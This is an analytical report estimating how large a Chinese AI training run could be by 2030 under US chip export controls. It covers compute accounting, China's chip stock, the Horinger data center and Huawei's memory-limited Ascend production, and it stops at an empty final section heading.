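# Projections of the largest Chinese AI training runs by 2030 under US chip export controls

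## What sets the size of a training run, and what do the chip controls restrict?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), along with the machines and components that Chinese firms would need to make their own. The restrictions matter because developers need a very large amount of computation to produce AI models. A training run is the continuous computation that produces one model, not counting the many smaller experiments that come before it. Other things being equal, a run that uses more computation generally yields a more capable model. The size of the largest run a Chinese developer could complete by the end of 2030 depends on how many chips Chinese firms can make, buy, smuggle or rent, and how many of those one firm would commit to a single model.

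### From chips to operations

The unit of size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two ways of estimating how many FLOP went into a model. One works from the model's design and its training data, which is no help for a model that nobody has designed yet. The other works from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × seconds of training

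Utilization is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. *Estimation*, the method notes for the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models, gives 30–50% as the usual range for large runs. In its small example from 2020, the image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 chip-days to train on Nvidia's V100, which peaks at 125 trillion operations per second. At 30% utilization, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

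A run in 2030 would be far larger, and the customary yardstick for it is a later Nvidia chip, the H100, which began shipping in 2022. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A footnote in the datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) explains that such figures assume "sparsity", a technique that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation, and that the speed without it is half as high. Large training runs generally do without sparsity, so the useful figure is about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second. A million such chips, running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 30% utilization, give

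1,000,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 5.1 × 10^27 FLOP,

or more than 600,000 times the computation behind iGPT-L. At 50% utilization the same cluster would reach about 8.5 × 10^27.

Assuming 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the estimated size of a training run, because a chip calculates faster when it stores each number with fewer binary digits. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the rough rule that halving the digits doubles the speed. The million-chip run above therefore comes to 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP if the developer trains in 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's database counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so two forecasts of the same cluster can differ twofold even if they make the same physical assumptions. Since 8-bit and 4-bit formats are now common, the 8-bit count is the more sensible one for 2030, but it has to be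 halved before it is compared with a 16-bit estimate.

Epoch AI estimates that the total computation used to train leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. The number of chips per run grew about 1.7-fold a year, training time 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. Utilization has barely changed, rising about 10% a year across the 22 models with usable data, with a margin of error that includes zero. Export controls mainly restrict the number of chips and their speed, so a developer with fewer and slower chips might hope to compensate by training for longer.

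Training for longer helps only up to a point, because a developer that waits can start later with better chips and algorithms and overtake a rival whose run began too early. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at around nine months, with a 90% interval of roughly six to fourteen, and expects frontier runs to reach it in about 2027. Nine months on the million-chip cluster would yield 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, compared with 5.1 × 10^27 in the 100-day example. This two- to threefold gain cannot offset a tenfold shortage of chips.

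### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Chinese firms use a mixture of chips, from old Nvidia models to Huawei's Ascend series, so forecasts need a common unit to add them up. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) defines it as a chip's peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, divided by that of the H100. A chip with half the H100's speed counts as 0.5 H100e.

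The measure leaves out memory, software and the links between chips, so it can badly understate the usefulness of a chip like Nvidia's H20, which was designed for the Chinese market. The ChinaTalk newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers took nearly 1.5 million H20s, which come to only about 224,000 H100e. But the H20 has high memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves in and out of memory), and it is arguably better than the H100 for serving a finished model to users. Raw arithmetic is a fairer guide for training, but still an imperfect one, because developers now use part of their training computation to have the model generate long answers and to reward the good ones, and generating text strains memory much as serving users does.

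For Huawei's chips, H100e probably errs in the other direction, overstating their performance. You and colleagues assume a peak of 1,500 to 1,600 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the Ascend 910C, or just under 0.8 H100e. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. If that holds for large training runs, the figure based on peak performance is about a third too high. Part of the gap comes from Huawei's software, which is much less mature than Nvidia's. However, Epoch AI notes that Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips in one high-speed group, compared with 72 in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, and H100e doesn't account for that advantage either. A cautious forecaster would keep the H100e count unchanged and assume lower utilization for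 a cluster of Ascends.

The choice of measure can change how fast computing capacity appears to grow, as well as how large it appears. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists a new index, published in November 2026, that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The index covers running models, but no comparable correction exists for training them.

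Some authors count in B300-equivalents, after a newer Nvidia chip. Epoch AI gives the B300 a peak of 13.5 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second. Weighting each operation by its number of bits, as American export rules do, makes one B300 worth 3.4 H100s. Dividing the B300's 4-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed would give nearly seven, which is too high because it counts a 4-bit operation as equal to an 8-bit one. In 8-bit arithmetic the ratio is below 3.4, because the B300 improves on its predecessor, the B200, mainly in 4-bit work, and ChinaTalk puts the B200 at about 2.5 H100s. A forecast of one million B300-equivalents therefore means 2.5 to 3.4 million H100e, and an 8-bit training estimate should use the lower figure.

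### The parts of a chip and the rules that bear on them

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the calculating. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by stacking ordinary memory dies, sits beside it, holding data and feeding it to the logic die at high speed. Both rest on an interposer, a slab of silicon with thousands of fine connections. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, combine two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. Assembling these parts, known as packaging, is also difficult. Epoch AI points out that larger packages offer more chances of failure and that each failure wastes a larger amount of expensive silicon.

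Few companies can make these parts at the leading edge, so a government that can regulate those companies has a great deal of leverage. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all the logic dies. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the HBM, which Epoch AI describes as the most expensive component of the chip. The finest circuits also require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print patterns with light of very short wavelength. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes these machines, and China is not allowed to buy them. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, has to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

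Washington has imposed its chip controls in three main packages of rules. The first dates from 7 October 2022 and is described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It required licenses to export advanced AI chips to China and to export goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. It also required licenses for equipment going to Chinese factories that make logic chips at the 16 or 14 nm node or below, or DRAM, the memory used to make HBM, at 18 nm or less. A node is a generation of manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits. License applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial. The rules also covered many goods made abroad with American technology, so they apply to TSMC.

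This package defined a restricted chip partly by how fast it could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia reduced that speed and kept selling. The resulting A800 and H800 kept roughly the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the communication test and added one for performance density, meaning performance relative to the area of the die, so that nobody could evade the limit with many small chips (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). According to Export Compliance Daily, the new rules cover any chip with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more, and chips from 1,600 upward if their density is high enough. Total processing performance is peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. The H100 scores about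 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 limit. The H20, which Nvidia designed around the new thresholds, scores about half the limit. Washington's later decisions on selling the H20 and the far stronger H200 changed what Chinese firms may buy.

The 2023 package also required licenses for sales of controlled chips to any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries abroad. It told foundries, which make chips designed by other companies, to check their customers more carefully. The foundry provision did not work immediately. According to McGuire, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

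Memory was the last to be restricted, in December 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a separate product in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The Bureau also announced controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and added 140 organizations to the Entity List, the government's register of foreign parties that need a license to receive American goods. The full text of the rule, the Bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), extends American jurisdiction to certain chipmaking tools produced abroad if they contain a chip made with American equipment, which the Bureau presumes is true of practically every chip.

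A Chinese firm that wants a leading AI chip cannot order advanced logic dies from TSMC or freely buy HBM from the Korean and American makers. The equipment controls also hold back SMIC's attempts to replace those dies and slow the Chinese memory firms. Packaging is the least restricted part, since none of the Bureau's three announcements lists a control on it as such. The announced controls also did not stop a Chinese company from renting time on restricted chips in someone else's data center. Washington did not address that gap until the remote-access rule, which has been in force since 19 November 2026.

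### Three scenarios and one deadline

The rules have changed so often that a single forecast for 2030 would mostly be a guess about politics. Separate projections under three different policies are more useful.

In the *unchanged* scenario, the rules and enforcement of December 2026 continue through 2030. Chinese computing power still grows, because Chinese factories keep expanding and firms keep using whatever channels remain open.

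In the *tightened* scenario, the United States allows no sales of advanced AI chips to China, puts effective limits on Chinese use of data centers abroad and reduces smuggling. It also imposes stricter controls on memory and chipmaking tools. These controls would take longer to have an effect than the other measures, because a factory can keep running for years on machines it already has.

The *loosened* scenario requires Washington to allow large sales of chips at least as good as the H200, or to let Chinese firms rent chips freely abroad. It also requires Beijing to let its firms buy or rent them, which is not guaranteed. McGuire wrote in December 2025 that China was refusing imports of certain American chips, including the H20, and that this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. If it was instead a settled policy to protect Chinese chipmakers, a change in US policy alone would achieve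 much less.

In all three cases, "by 2030" means that the run finishes on or before 31 December 2030, whether or not the developer has released the model by then. Chips that arrive late in the year can therefore contribute very little. A 100-day run has to begin by 22 September. Developers can add chips during a run, as Epoch AI observes, but a chip that joins for the last 30 days does less than a third of the computation it would have done from the start. Chips also take time to install. If that takes three months, a chip delivered after late June misses part of the run, and one delivered after September misses all of it.

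The loss is larger than it sounds, because when production is growing fast, more of each year's output comes late in the year. If Chinese supply grew at the recent world pace, which Epoch AI estimates as a doubling every nine months, about 61% of the computing power delivered in 2030 would arrive in the second half of the year.

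## How much AI computing power do Chinese developers have now?

Nobody has published a full inventory of China's AI chips. The most detailed public estimates put the computing power available to Chinese developers at the start of 2026 at about 2.8 million H100e, more than a third of it in data centers abroad. A training run needs thousands of chips that work closely together, so its possible size also depends on how many chips the largest Chinese sites hold and how well China's own chips perform over a long run.

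### The national total

ChinaTalk reached its figure by adding up the chips from each source. Chinese designers supplied about 904,000 H100e, more than three-quarters of it from Huawei. Legal imports came to about 460,000 H100e and smuggled chips to about 452,000. The remaining 1.03 million was computing power that Chinese firms used remotely in data centers abroad. The 90% range for the total runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of that uncertainty comes from smuggling and remote use. ChinaTalk had no sales records for these, so it ran simulations that drew random values from a plausible range for each unknown. The count does not account for chips that have burned out.

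A day later the newsletter published a second estimate, which started from workloads. ChinaTalk estimated that serving every chatbot, business application, recommendation feed and surveillance system in China would take 237,000 H100e running around the clock. It assumed that deployed chips are busy 55% of the time, which raised the requirement to about 431,000. It added another 128,000 for training, for a total of about 558,000. The training figure came from scaling up the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model into a national budget of 298 million H100e-hours a year, and assuming that training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilization. Finally, ChinaTalk assumed that only 20% of all the chips Chinese firms have acquired are at work at any given moment, so it divided 558,000 by 0.2 to estimate that they have acquired 2.8 million H100e.

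The match between the two totals is weak evidence that either is right. The final step divides by 20%, which multiplies the result by five, and the 20% comes from conversations and commonly proposed ranges, not measurement. The total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%, so any supply count between those figures would have seemed to confirm the estimate.

The calculation also appears to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips waiting for queries or for the next training run, and the 20% then allows for idle training hardware again. On average, about 271,000 H100e would be in use at any moment, with 237,000 serving users and about 34,000 training (298 million training hours spread over the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing 271,000 by 0.2 gives 1.4 million, half the published total.

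A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's first article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops, or 1.59 × 10^21 operations per second, at the end of 2025. That equals about 800,000 H100e if the government was counting 8-bit operations, or 1.6 million if it was counting 16-bit ones. The 16-bit figure is fairly close to ChinaTalk's total of about 1.8 million H100e for chips inside China.

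Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. China's share by number of chips is higher, about 18%, because Chinese buyers rely more on less powerful chips. The estimate is based on trade records, plus chips made in China. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, so customs data can show where they go next, according to a Taiwanese news report on the study (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

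Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a lower estimate, that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Most of the disagreement disappears once the estimates cover the same chips. Epoch AI's figure includes only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought openly. The nearest equivalent in ChinaTalk's count is legal imports plus Huawei's output, which total 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8% of the world's 20 million. Adding smuggled chips and those from other Chinese designers raises this to 1.8 million, or 9%, close to the customs-based share. Adding offshore computing power brings the share to 14%. However, ChinaTalk took much of its chip data from Epoch AI, so this comparison checks the definitions more than it independently confirms the figures.

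| Estimate | Result | Smuggled chips | Rented offshore compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-side count | 2.8 million H100e | Included | Included |
| Workload-based count | 2.8 million H100e | Included implicitly | Included implicitly |
| Customs-based share | About 10% of the world total since 2022 | Included only where trade records capture them | Excluded |
| Ownership-based share | Just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025 | Excluded | Excluded |

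Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100e, which is higher than ChinaTalk's. Epoch describes this as roughly a third of China's total, which implies about 2 million H100e inside the country, a reasonable round figure for the start of 2026.

These stocks have grown since, but probably more slowly than the world's. The American share of newly acquired computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, 何 reports, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for the world, ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e would have become 7.3 million by the end of 2026. If the Chinese stock instead grew between 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold during 2026, it is now about 4 to 7 million H100e, of which 2.7 to 4.5 million is inside China. This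 extrapolation leaves out the uncertainty in the starting figure.

### The largest sites

No Chinese developer can train a model on China's whole stock of AI chips, because the chips belong to many companies and some of them do not work well together. Cunningham notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026) that accelerators from different Chinese makers use different software, communication systems and number formats. Firms can use different brands for separate jobs, such as running experiments or serving users, but there is little public evidence of anyone training one model across several brands.

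Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest known clusters of a single brand. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate its size in megawatts from the type, size and number of its cooling units. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling capacity indicates how much power the servers inside can draw. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the north zone have few cooling towers and probably do not house powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones have enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment.

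The images also helped show which buildings were in use. Moving fan blades left colored "ghosts" in some, and one showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. By August 2026, three of the four buildings appeared to be running.

Satellite images cannot show which chips are inside the buildings, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each one with the chips it had been selling about four months earlier. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also scales each building's capacity down to about 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the area. The resulting estimate for August 2026 is 170 MW and 81,000 H100e (90% range: 36,000 to 141,000), from about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Epoch AI expects a fourth building to raise the total to 104,000 H100e by late December 2026, and a fifth to raise it to 141,000 H100e and 351 MW in early 2028.

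Even so, the site had only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The ratio implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100e. At the top of the 90% range for Horinger, the Chinese site would still have about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

Horinger is probably not an unusually small site to use for the comparison. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed it: VNET's Bayin site in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, and Huawei's campus in Wuhu. The energy group Envision has finished what it calls the world's largest single-unit AI computing facility, also in Ulanqab, according to China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026). Horinger's north zone is a reason to treat such claims with caution until there is evidence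 of the chips or the cooling.

Larger clusters are on the way. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, part of a project that could eventually draw about a gigawatt. The Horinger projection implies that each 950DT equals about half an H100e, so 160,000 would equal roughly 80,000 H100e, about the size of Horinger in August. But DeepSeek intends to use the chips to run its models for users and has no current plans to train on them.

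### Can Chinese chips carry a large training run?

DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Ascend chips in 2025, could not complete the run and went back to Nvidia hardware. That year Epoch AI described the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they could get them.

It is less clear how much Ascend chips contributed to training DeepSeek's V4 model, released in preview in April 2026. According to Cunningham, Reuters reported that they had done some of the training. But "training" can mean pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens (short pieces of text), or the lighter work that follows. Much of the later work consists of having the model generate answers and scoring them. Separate groups of chips can do this without constantly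 exchanging data, which suits Ascends better. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham judges this enough for much of the later training, but finds no proof that V4 was pre-trained on Ascends.

The best evidence that domestic chips can handle pre-training comes from the delivery company Meituan, which disclosed in June 2026 that it had trained its LongCat-2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses about 48 billion of them for each token. At six operations per active parameter per token, training on the model's 35 trillion tokens of data would take about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

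Meituan did not name the chip, but it said each one had less memory than Nvidia's H800. That rules out the Ascend 910C and the 950 series, so the chip was probably the 910B or something similar. By ChinaTalk's figures, a 910B equals about a third of an H100e, so the cluster would have equaled only about 17,000 H100e. The run is impressive more for the number of chips Meituan kept working together than for their combined power. Meituan is the only source for its claim that it never had to roll the model back to an earlier state.

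The company also did not disclose how long the run took or what utilization it achieved. Cunningham assumes that chips reach 30% of their peak speed while the run is making progress, which is what Huawei reported for a carefully tuned run of its Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 Ascends. He also assumes that failures, restarts and communication delays leave only 40% to 75% of the elapsed time productive. His central estimate is that the run took about 33 days on 50,000 chips. Multiplying the two assumptions gives an overall utilization of about 12% to 23%, compared with the usual 30–50% for large runs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Huawei, because utilization figures for Nvidia clusters do not always deduct downtime.

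Cunningham's comparison with Nvidia's newer GB300 suggests a similar penalty. The GB300 has about five times the raw computing power of an Ascend 950DT, but he estimates that it delivers eight to ten times as much useful training. An Ascend cluster would therefore use its peak computing power 50% to 63% as efficiently as an Nvidia cluster, achieving 20% to 25% utilization if the Nvidia cluster achieves 40%. These estimates come from a model and are not based on a measured run of comparable size, but 20% seems a fair assumption for a large Ascend cluster today. Utilization could rise by 2030. Huawei says that it has cut daily training failures by 70% and raised utilization 1.5-fold, although it has not said from what level.

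The 910C also lacks native support for FP8, the 8-bit format for numbers with a fractional part that DeepSeek uses in training, and its H100e rating does not reflect this handicap. The chip's 8-bit rating is for whole numbers, which are useful for running a finished model but much less so for pre-training. A developer would probably have to train in 16-bit arithmetic, at half the nominal speed. The 950 series supports FP8, so its lower rating of about half an H100e understates its value for training relative to the 910C.

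Leading Chinese developers still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs. The largest Chinese run with a usable public estimate is probably the one behind Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Cunningham estimates that it used about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used, so he assumed the same 35 trillion tokens as LongCat, and the true figure could easily be twice or half as high.

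The hardware already in place would allow a larger run. If one developer had all of Horinger's August capacity for 100 days, and trained in 16-bit arithmetic at 20% utilization, the run would come to

81,000 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.2 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP,

or almost six times the estimate for Kimi K3. Nobody has yet shown that an Ascend cluster of that size can stay productive for 100 days, and Huawei would have to turn away the site's other users for the duration.

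## How many AI chips can China make by 2030 with the memory it can obtain?

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's production model. The 2026 chips are equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s (H100e). That is less than 4% of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia, and at most 6% across the model's uncertainty ranges. Only about a seventh of Huawei's 880,000 H100e relies on HBM made in China. The rest uses smuggled HBM, slower types of memory, or foreign HBM that Huawei has nearly run out of. Output in 2030 therefore depends largely on how quickly Chinese firms learn to make HBM in volume.

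### Why memory is scarcer than logic dies

Factories make many dies on each wafer, a thin disc of silicon. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) projected that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm or better in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei needs little of that capacity for its AI chips. About 1.07 million of its 2026 chips belong to the 950 series, each with two logic dies of roughly 400 square millimetres. A standard wafer is about 70,700 square millimetres, so the dies would fill some 12,000 wafers if no silicon were wasted. Even if only 30% of the silicon ended up in working chips, Huawei would need 40,000 wafers, or 6% of SMIC's advanced capacity for 2026.

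Huawei also had a reserve of dies that TSMC had illicitly made for it. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the wafer forecast, calculates that they were enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to have more dies in 2025 than it could pair with HBM. They also point out that in trade talks that year, Beijing asked Washington to relax its HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

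Prices in 2026 are also consistent with a shortage of HBM. Chinese chipmakers have been buying it through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Huawei and three smaller designers have raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose.

Some analysts put more weight on logic as a constraint. McGuire notes that the Ascend 950 is less powerful than its predecessor, the 910C, and suggests that SMIC may be struggling to make good AI chips at scale. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) describes China's access to advanced logic, HBM and packaging as "severely constrained". SMIC probably has poor yields, meaning that a large share of its dies do not work. Huawei shrank its dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, and smaller dies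 are less likely to contain a defect. A firm with spare wafers can also make up for poor yields by processing more of them, at a cost, but Huawei has no similar reserve of HBM.

### Where Huawei's memory comes from in 2026

Epoch AI estimates how many chips each source of memory can support. The last column gives the computing power of those chips, at about 0.8 H100e per 910C and 0.5 per 950.

| Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
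|---|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory | 750,000 Ascend 950PR | 380,000 |
| Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 Ascend 910C | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 Ascend 950DT | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 Ascend 950DT | 40,000 |

The stockpile dates from late 2024. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent seven million stacks of HBM to China in the month between the announcement of the HBM controls and the compliance deadline. Chinese buyers accumulated a total of about 13 million stacks, each holding 16 GB. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 166 million GB. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 122 million GB, including memory lost in failed packaging. The remaining 45 million GB is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at 128 GB each, if a fifth of the memory is lost in packaging. Smuggled HBM replaced some of the stockpiled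 memory in 2025, leaving enough for another 150,000 chips.

The smuggling figures are much less reliable. Analysts suspect two distributors of Samsung memory of supplying restricted HBM to China, and both companies publish their monthly revenue. Epoch AI treats revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled HBM, converts it to memory at $15 per GB and assigns 80% to Huawei. It calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues thought this channel had closed in 2025 after they exposed it. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) reports that other channels have stayed open, with HBM re-exported through foreign offices and partner companies in third countries. Some intermediaries put the HBM into partly assembled modules that can still enter China legally, and firms there remove it and repackage it with Chinese logic dies.

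Half of the year's chips use no HBM. The 950PR probably has memory similar to LPDDR, a cheaper kind common in phones and laptops. Its memory bandwidth is 1.6 TB per second, compared with 4 TB per second for the 950DT. Huawei designed the chip for prefill, the stage in which a trained model processes a user's input, because prefill needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data. Pre-training does too, so the 950PR may be more useful for it than its bandwidth suggests. But Patel and colleagues consider such memory unsuitable for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model trains on generated answers, so a developer that pre-trained on 950PRs would probably need other chips for that stage.

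Chinese HBM is the smallest of the three main sources and the one that has to grow. Most of it comes from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest DRAM maker. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT was devoting 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 by the end of 2026. A full year at the higher rate would be 360,000 wafers, but Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Chips completed in 2026 therefore use wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. If production rises steadily, that is about 100,000 wafers. Epoch AI notes that the two timing assumptions together reduce its estimate for the year by a factor of four.

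Wang and colleagues estimate a yield of about 35% for the individual dies on those wafers and 70% for stacking and packaging them, so only about a quarter of the potential output is usable. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output and all of the output from XMC, a smaller manufacturer, and that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT. That would be enough memory for 240,000 chips with 96 GB each, or 23 million GB in total. These figures imply that each CXMT wafer would supply about 270 GB of usable memory.

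Even this may be too high for 2026. Reuters reported in late October that CXMT expected to begin limited production of HBM3E, a newer type of HBM, within two months. A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was nevertheless shipping HBM under its own name without identifying the supplier, which could be Chinese or foreign. Without any domestic supply, Huawei's output for 2026 would be about 14% lower.

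### Output through 2028

Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei will lose the memory behind nearly two-fifths of its 2026 computing power. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's HBM capacity to reach 55,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. On the same timing assumptions, CXMT would supply about 385,000 wafers for chips completed in 2027 and 725,000 for those completed in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that domestic HBM alone would let Huawei produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Domestic HBM alone would have supported about 120,000 H100e in 2026, and interpolating gives around 400,000 for 2027.

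The eightfold increase from 2026 to 2028 assumes that CXMT uses more wafers for HBM and gets more usable memory from each one. The 2028 result requires about 500 GB per wafer, nearly twice the 2026 figure, which would take much better yields, denser dies or both.

Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, will offset part of that gain. It will carry 288 GB of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). This is three times as much as the 96 GB version of the 950DT, but the 960DT will have only about twice the computing power, so each gigabyte of HBM will support about a third less computation. Large models do need the extra memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2028 output would equal 2.8 million H100s in memory bandwidth.

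Releasing the 960DT sooner won't do much for total output, because each chip will still need 288 GB of memory. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) puts the launch in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than Huawei had planned. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that the company also admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

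Non-HBM memory could prevent a slump in chip production in 2027. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap that the company planned to keep using it, but Huawei has since announced a separate 960PR for the third quarter of 2027. If the 960PR, like the 950PR, does not use HBM, Huawei could continue to make several hundred thousand H100e a year without it. Huawei would need to do so to meet McGuire's median assumption of two million Ascend 950s in 2027, or about 1 million H100e, because domestic HBM would support less than half of that total. McGuire did not model memory supply.

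Smuggled HBM could also noticeably increase chip production, because the domestic supply is so small. At $15 per GB, $1 billion would buy 67 million GB, enough for about 230,000 Ascend 960s before packaging losses. That is almost a quarter of the number that domestic HBM would support in 2028. Epoch AI calls $15 a very conservative estimate of the price, and at $45 per GB, $1 billion would buy enough memory for only 77,000 chips. In an extreme case, Huawei would smuggle in ten times its domestic supply in 2028 and raise its output to about 11 million H100e. Epoch AI considers this implausible, since the memory would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 per GB. HBM is also scarce worldwide, and Wang and colleagues argue that its makers have little reason to risk breaking export controls for Chinese customers.

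### Other chip designers

Huawei competes for CXMT's memory with Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, which all design AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. This affects the national total less than it affects Huawei, because the other firms also use the memory in Chinese AI chips. If they get as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei does, Chinese HBM would support about 1.5 million H100e across all firms in 2028.

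Forecasts that count chips can sound much more bullish. ProPakistani's *China Overcomes US Sanctions With Local Chip Shipments to Hit 5 Million* reports that JPMorgan expects Chinese designers to ship 5 million AI chips in 2028, up from about 1 million in 2025. Goldman Sachs estimated that Cambricon alone could ship 2.3 million by 2030. But many of these chips may be small or use slower memory. If the average chip in JPMorgan's forecast were as powerful as an Ascend 950, the 5 million would equal about 2.5 million H100e.

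Bernstein Research expects China's domestic supply of AI chips to overtake demand in 2028, with $91 billion of output and $88 billion of demand, Aigazine reports. This forecast can be consistent with the low estimates of computing power because it measures output in dollars. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000, or $40,000 per H100e, so $91 billion would buy only 2.3 million H100e. Chinese firms could spend their entire AI chip budget and still have a small fraction of the computing power that American firms buy.

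### How output could reach 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030

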